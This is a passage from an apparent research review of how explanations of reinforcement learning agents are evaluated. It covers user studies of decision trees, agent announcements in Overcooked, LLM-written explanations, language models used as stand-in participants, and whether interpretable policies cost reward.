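Each person could see one robot or both. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports one study of each kind. Participants who see only one type of explanation can't carry over what they learned from another, but differences between people make the results noisier. Showing participants every type lets them compare the types directly. Either way, the experiment would need to be fairly large. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct requires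 about 290 people per group if each answers one question, and fewer if each answers several.

Asking people to predict the agent's next move is easy to score, but Gyevnar and Towers point out that the move can be easy to guess and that one move among hundreds explains little. They also suggest asking people to identify the agent's goal, or to say what would have to change for it to act differently.

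To test whether people can find faults, the researchers could plant one, such as steering by a stain on the floor, and ask them what the robot will do after someone moves the charger. To test whether people know when to rely on the robot, the researchers could have staff decide before each trip whether to let it go or take over. If the robot succeeds on 70% of trips, someone who always trusts it makes the right decision 70% of the time. An explanation has to help people do better than 70% by taking over on the right trips.

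### Working through a tree by hand

The closest test of a built-in form is *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which trained decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, with a short formula at the end of each branch. In a tree for landing a spacecraft, for example, one branch sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2.

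In one study, 34 people used a driving policy in three forms: a tree, the same kind of rules written out as text, and a neural network. Three times for each form, participants received the car's observations and calculated its acceleration and lane change themselves. They got more answers right with the tree than with the network. They also worked faster with the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The tree and the text did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

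Practice didn't improve the results. Participants were fastest and most accurate the first time, perhaps because they grew tired or because the later questions involved more traffic. A picture of the traffic didn't help either.

This is good evidence that people can simulate a small tree more easily than a network. But a driver wouldn't be given a network's weights and a calculator to understand it. A company that decides against a tree would more likely use a network with an explanation, which the study didn't include. Participants also had the rules in front of them, so the results don't show whether they could predict what the car would do on a real road. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar test with 15 people, who worked out how a tree, a list of rules and a small network would balance a pole on a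 cart.

### An agent that announces its next task

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations built into an agent's policy during a live task. In the game Overcooked, 38 people made soup with the agent. The upper part of its policy chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot, and the lower part carries it out. The agent can therefore announce its current subtask without a separate model to explain its behaviour.

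Fourteen people played without announcements, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them. People with announcements scored 114 on average and improved by 9.3 points per session, compared with 125 and 4.6 for those without. Either difference could be due to chance, since a study this small could reliably detect only large effects. The spoken announcements had the clearest effect, which was to make people feel less connected to the agent. Those who heard them rated their bond with it at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no announcements.

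Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that people took the spoken announcements as commitments. The agent chooses its subtask again at every step, so it may announce one and then switch to another. One participant noticed that it kept saying it would do one thing and then did something else. An announcement can accurately report the agent's current choice but poorly predict what it does next. Training could penalise unnecessary switches, which would make the same announcements more useful.

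All the participants played with the same agent, so the study measures the effect of the announcements, not of the agent's structure. The effect may depend on experience, and most of these participants often played video games. In an earlier Minecraft study that Fernandes and Sardinha summarise, novices did better with short status messages but not with a full decision tree, while experts did worse with explanations.

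### Explaining a finished agent

Other studies test explanations added to an agent without changing its policy. In *ReShap* (2026), Qian, Guo and Zhao distilled a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree. They asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four situations and rate their trust in it. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility and trust. However, every participant used the same tree, so the study can't show whether people understood the agent better than they would have with another tree, the original network or no explanation.

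The tree's questions are also about numbered features that a network extracted from the screen. Someone can check whether feature 13 is above 0.81 without knowing what feature 13 is, so a correct answer shows that the person can follow the tree, not that they understand the game-playing agent. The four questions given to participants also list values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the printed tree starts with feature 13 and its worked example uses values below 12, so participants may have used a different tree from the one in the paper.

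*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could work out why an agent had failed. The agents learned to make coffee in a simulated world with unusual recipes. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, and showed 70 people a video and four snapshots of the agents failing. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of how the world should have looked for the agent to take the right action. Participants chose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it.

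| What the researchers changed | Correct with the extra images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an inessential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four cases | 65% | 27% |

The images more than doubled the share of correct answers, and the two groups took about the same time. This is the strongest result among these studies for finding the cause of a failure. But a person could often find the answer by comparing two pictures. Gyevnar and Towers warn that explanations of what would have changed an agent's action often contain the answer to the test question. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to repair the coffee machine's surroundings, but a correct answer doesn't show that the person could predict the agent's next failure.

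The group with the images also reported more trust in the agent, even though participants had seen it fail in all four cases. Understanding better why it fails might reasonably make people less willing to rely on it, at least in a kitchen where people move things. Neither this study nor Qian and colleagues' study measured whether people relied on the agent when it was right and stepped in when it was wrong.

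### When an explanation makes predictions worse

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to explain agents in a simulated rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The method first distils the agent's behaviour into a decision tree. The language model then describes the branch that leads to the current action in plain English.

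In the study, 29 people predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from four sources: the new method, a language model that received examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the branch, a template that listed the branch's rules, and a human expert. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the new method as with no explanation. If people were right half the time without an explanation, this would raise their accuracy to about 80%. People did about as well with the new method's explanations as with the expert's.

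The odds with the new method were also 14 times as high as with the explanations based on examples, and 18 times as high as with the template. If these ratios are comparable, people made worse predictions with either of those explanations than with none. The template contained the same rules as the new method, so the wording evidently mattered a lot.

The study's agents followed hand-written strategies, such as exploring every room before clearing rubble. These strategies are probably easier to put into words than a trained network's behavior. The study is therefore evidence that a later explanation can improve predictions, but not that it would do so for agents trained with reinforcement learning.

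### Why people can like the wrong explanation

Participants in the same study also compared explanations in pairs. They showed no significant preference for the new method's explanations over those based on examples, although the new method led to far better predictions. They preferred the human expert's explanations to the new method's, although the two led to similar accuracy. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still rated it as equal or better, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably detect statements the language model had made up.

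An explanation can be pleasant to read but rule out very little. "The robot takes an efficient route to its goal" is true of all 15 shortest routes to the charger, so it doesn't help anyone predict whether the robot will move up or left. "It goes left until it reaches the wall, then up" is duller but lets a reader predict every move. Someone rating both for clarity might well prefer the first.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a similar gap. In its study, 231 people watched a simulated car and predicted its next actions from five options, then did the same with an explanation in one of four formats. They predicted its actions more accurately with a decision tree than with text, but preferred the text. People with little experience of computer science did better with a modified version of the text, so the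 format that best helps people predict may differ between groups of users.

Gyevnar and Towers therefore distinguish subjective measures, such as satisfaction and confidence, from objective ones, such as correct predictions or a team's score. They object that researchers often call an explanation successful based on subjective measures alone. For example, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four Pong policies they found most interpretable, and told them they didn't have to read the policies carefully. Their answers may help predict which format experts would choose to use, but are weak evidence of which policy experts would understand best.

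Subjective measures are still useful, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. Gyevnar and Towers suggest collecting both subjective and objective measures and checking whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. The worst outcome is that people become more confident but no more accurate, which is roughly what happened when Hong and Roth showed volunteers GPT-4's explanations of its own answers.

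### Language models as participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of human participants. The model reads an explanation and predicts what another system will do. If its predictions improve, the researchers count the explanation as useful.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model can do well on such a test without using the explanation. The model was supposed to predict the answers of text classifiers, including their mistakes. For example, one classifier predicts a person's profession from a biography. But the language model can also work out the profession from the biography, which gives the same answer whenever the classifier is right.

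To make the classifier harder to predict, the researchers chose test cases so that it was wrong in half of them. A language model that always gave the true answer would score 50%. But with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, the language model scored above 70% on several datasets, so it evidently made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed its predictions only slightly, and telling it to imitate the classifier generally reduced its score.

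Very different explanations could lead to the same score. One method described the classifier's concept for dentists with words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", while another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both led to an average score of 71% on a set of cases about dentists, physicians and surgeons.

One remedy is to replace the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn what they mean. But Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that only revealed which label stood for which profession. It scored higher than every real concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an uninformative explanation in every test of this kind, using more cases where the classifier is wrong, and trying several language models.

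The same problem can arise with reinforcement learning agents. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 predict what the rescue agents would do, it tended by default to predict that an agent would clear rubble and help victims as soon as possible. For agents that did so, it correctly predicted the next move in ambiguous situations 85% of the time with the new method's explanations and 80% without information about the agent's behaviour. For agents that explored first, the figures were 90% and 30%. Explanations are easiest to evaluate on agents that behave unexpectedly, since a test that used only agents with the expected strategy would have made these explanations seem almost useless.

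### Program size and running time as substitutes

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, evaluated interpretability without human participants. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies: linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose questions combine several quantities, and small neural networks. They used the time each policy takes to choose an action as a substitute for the effort of working out one decision, and its size in bytes as a substitute for the effort of reading the whole policy.

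Computers run some kinds of calculation with special shortcuts, which would make the times misleading. The researchers therefore rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation after another. For MountainCar, the task in which a car has to swing its way out of a valley, one program calculates three scores from the position p and the velocity v:

- accelerate left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
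- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- accelerate right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. At p = −0.5 and v = −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it accelerates left. At the same position with v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it accelerates right. In both cases, the program chooses the same action as the small tree, which accelerates in the direction the car is already moving. However, a person needs six multiplications to work out what the program will do.

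Running time and size can rank policies differently. Trees run faster than networks because each decision uses only one branch, but a small network can take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This agrees with Lipton's argument that a large tree can be harder to understand than a compact network. Kohler and colleagues point out that their running times fit earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Those studies tested classification models, not agents that act over many steps.

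No kind of policy was best in every environment. A tree offered the best combination of simplicity and reward in Pong, and a small network did in LunarLander. In Seaquest, where the agent observes 180 quantities, none of the simpler policies reached the score the researchers had set for solving the game. The number of quantities an agent observes was the best predictor of how long a good policy took to run.

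Kohler and colleagues also tested how long it takes to verify properties of the networks, such as whether a lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. Verification time rose exponentially as the networks became larger and slower. They left out the trees, which need different software, so this result doesn't show that trees are quicker to verify than networks. Paleja and colleagues argue separately that the verification time for their trees grows only linearly.

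These measures are easy to compute and repeat, and they probably track the effort of calculating an action. They don't account for what the quantities mean, so a tree that tests feature 13 scores as well as one that tests the distance to the nearest pallet. Running time also doesn't show whether someone can predict a whole route, spot a fault or decide when to take over. All 40,000 policies came from distillation after training, so the results don't compare built-in interpretability with later explanation.

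### Whether interpretability costs performance

Restricting a policy to a form people can understand may increase the reward it earns, although many researchers assume the opposite. A restriction can never raise the best possible return, but training rarely finds the best possible policy, and it may find a better one when there are fewer to search through.

Paleja and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. On a simulated ring road with several lanes, their trees scored 33% higher on average than neural networks with hundreds of times as many parameters. In LunarLander, the simplest trees, with eight branches and one observed quantity in each formula, did worse. They scored 190, just below the 200 that counts as a successful landing. Trees with two quantities in each formula scored 258, and those with all eight quantities scored 301.

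The researchers also trained agents to join a busy motorway and leave it at a later exit. The table shows the results of ten test episodes.

| Policy | Parameters | Average return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 branches, 1 quantity per formula | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 branches, 2 quantities | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 branches, 1 quantity | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 branches, 2 quantities | 49 | 911 | 0 |
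| Tree, 8 branches, 1 quantity | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

The best tree earned slightly more than any of the networks and made no unsafe lane changes. The largest network was the only policy that braked hard enough to count as a collision. But the differences in return are small given that only ten episodes were run. The trees with only one quantity per formula all earned less than the networks, so a designer here would have needed to allow a second quantity to avoid losing return.

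Kohler and colleagues trained policies to imitate large networks playing Pong, and found that only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. They suggest that simplicity can act as regularisation, which helps a policy cope with new situations. But Pong can't require a simple policy, because the imitated networks were large. The more complex policies may just have been harder to train by imitation.

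The same caution applies when a simple policy fails, because another training method may find a better one, as the small trees for LunarLander suggest. Seaquest is stronger evidence that keeping a policy simple hurts performance, since several kinds of policy failed there. However, they were all produced by distillation, and none was very large.

Qian and colleagues' results show that how well a simple policy performs can depend heavily on the agent it imitates. In the Atari game Road Runner, trees earned 99% of one network's return and 103% of another's. In LunarLander, a tree earned 82% of the return of an agent trained with PPO but only 46% of the return of one trained with DQN. A set of linear formulas earned nearly twice as much as the same DQN agent, even though it agreed with that agent in fewer states than the tree did.

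These comparisons all measure simplicity by the policy's form, size or running time. None measures how return changes as people become better at predicting the agent.
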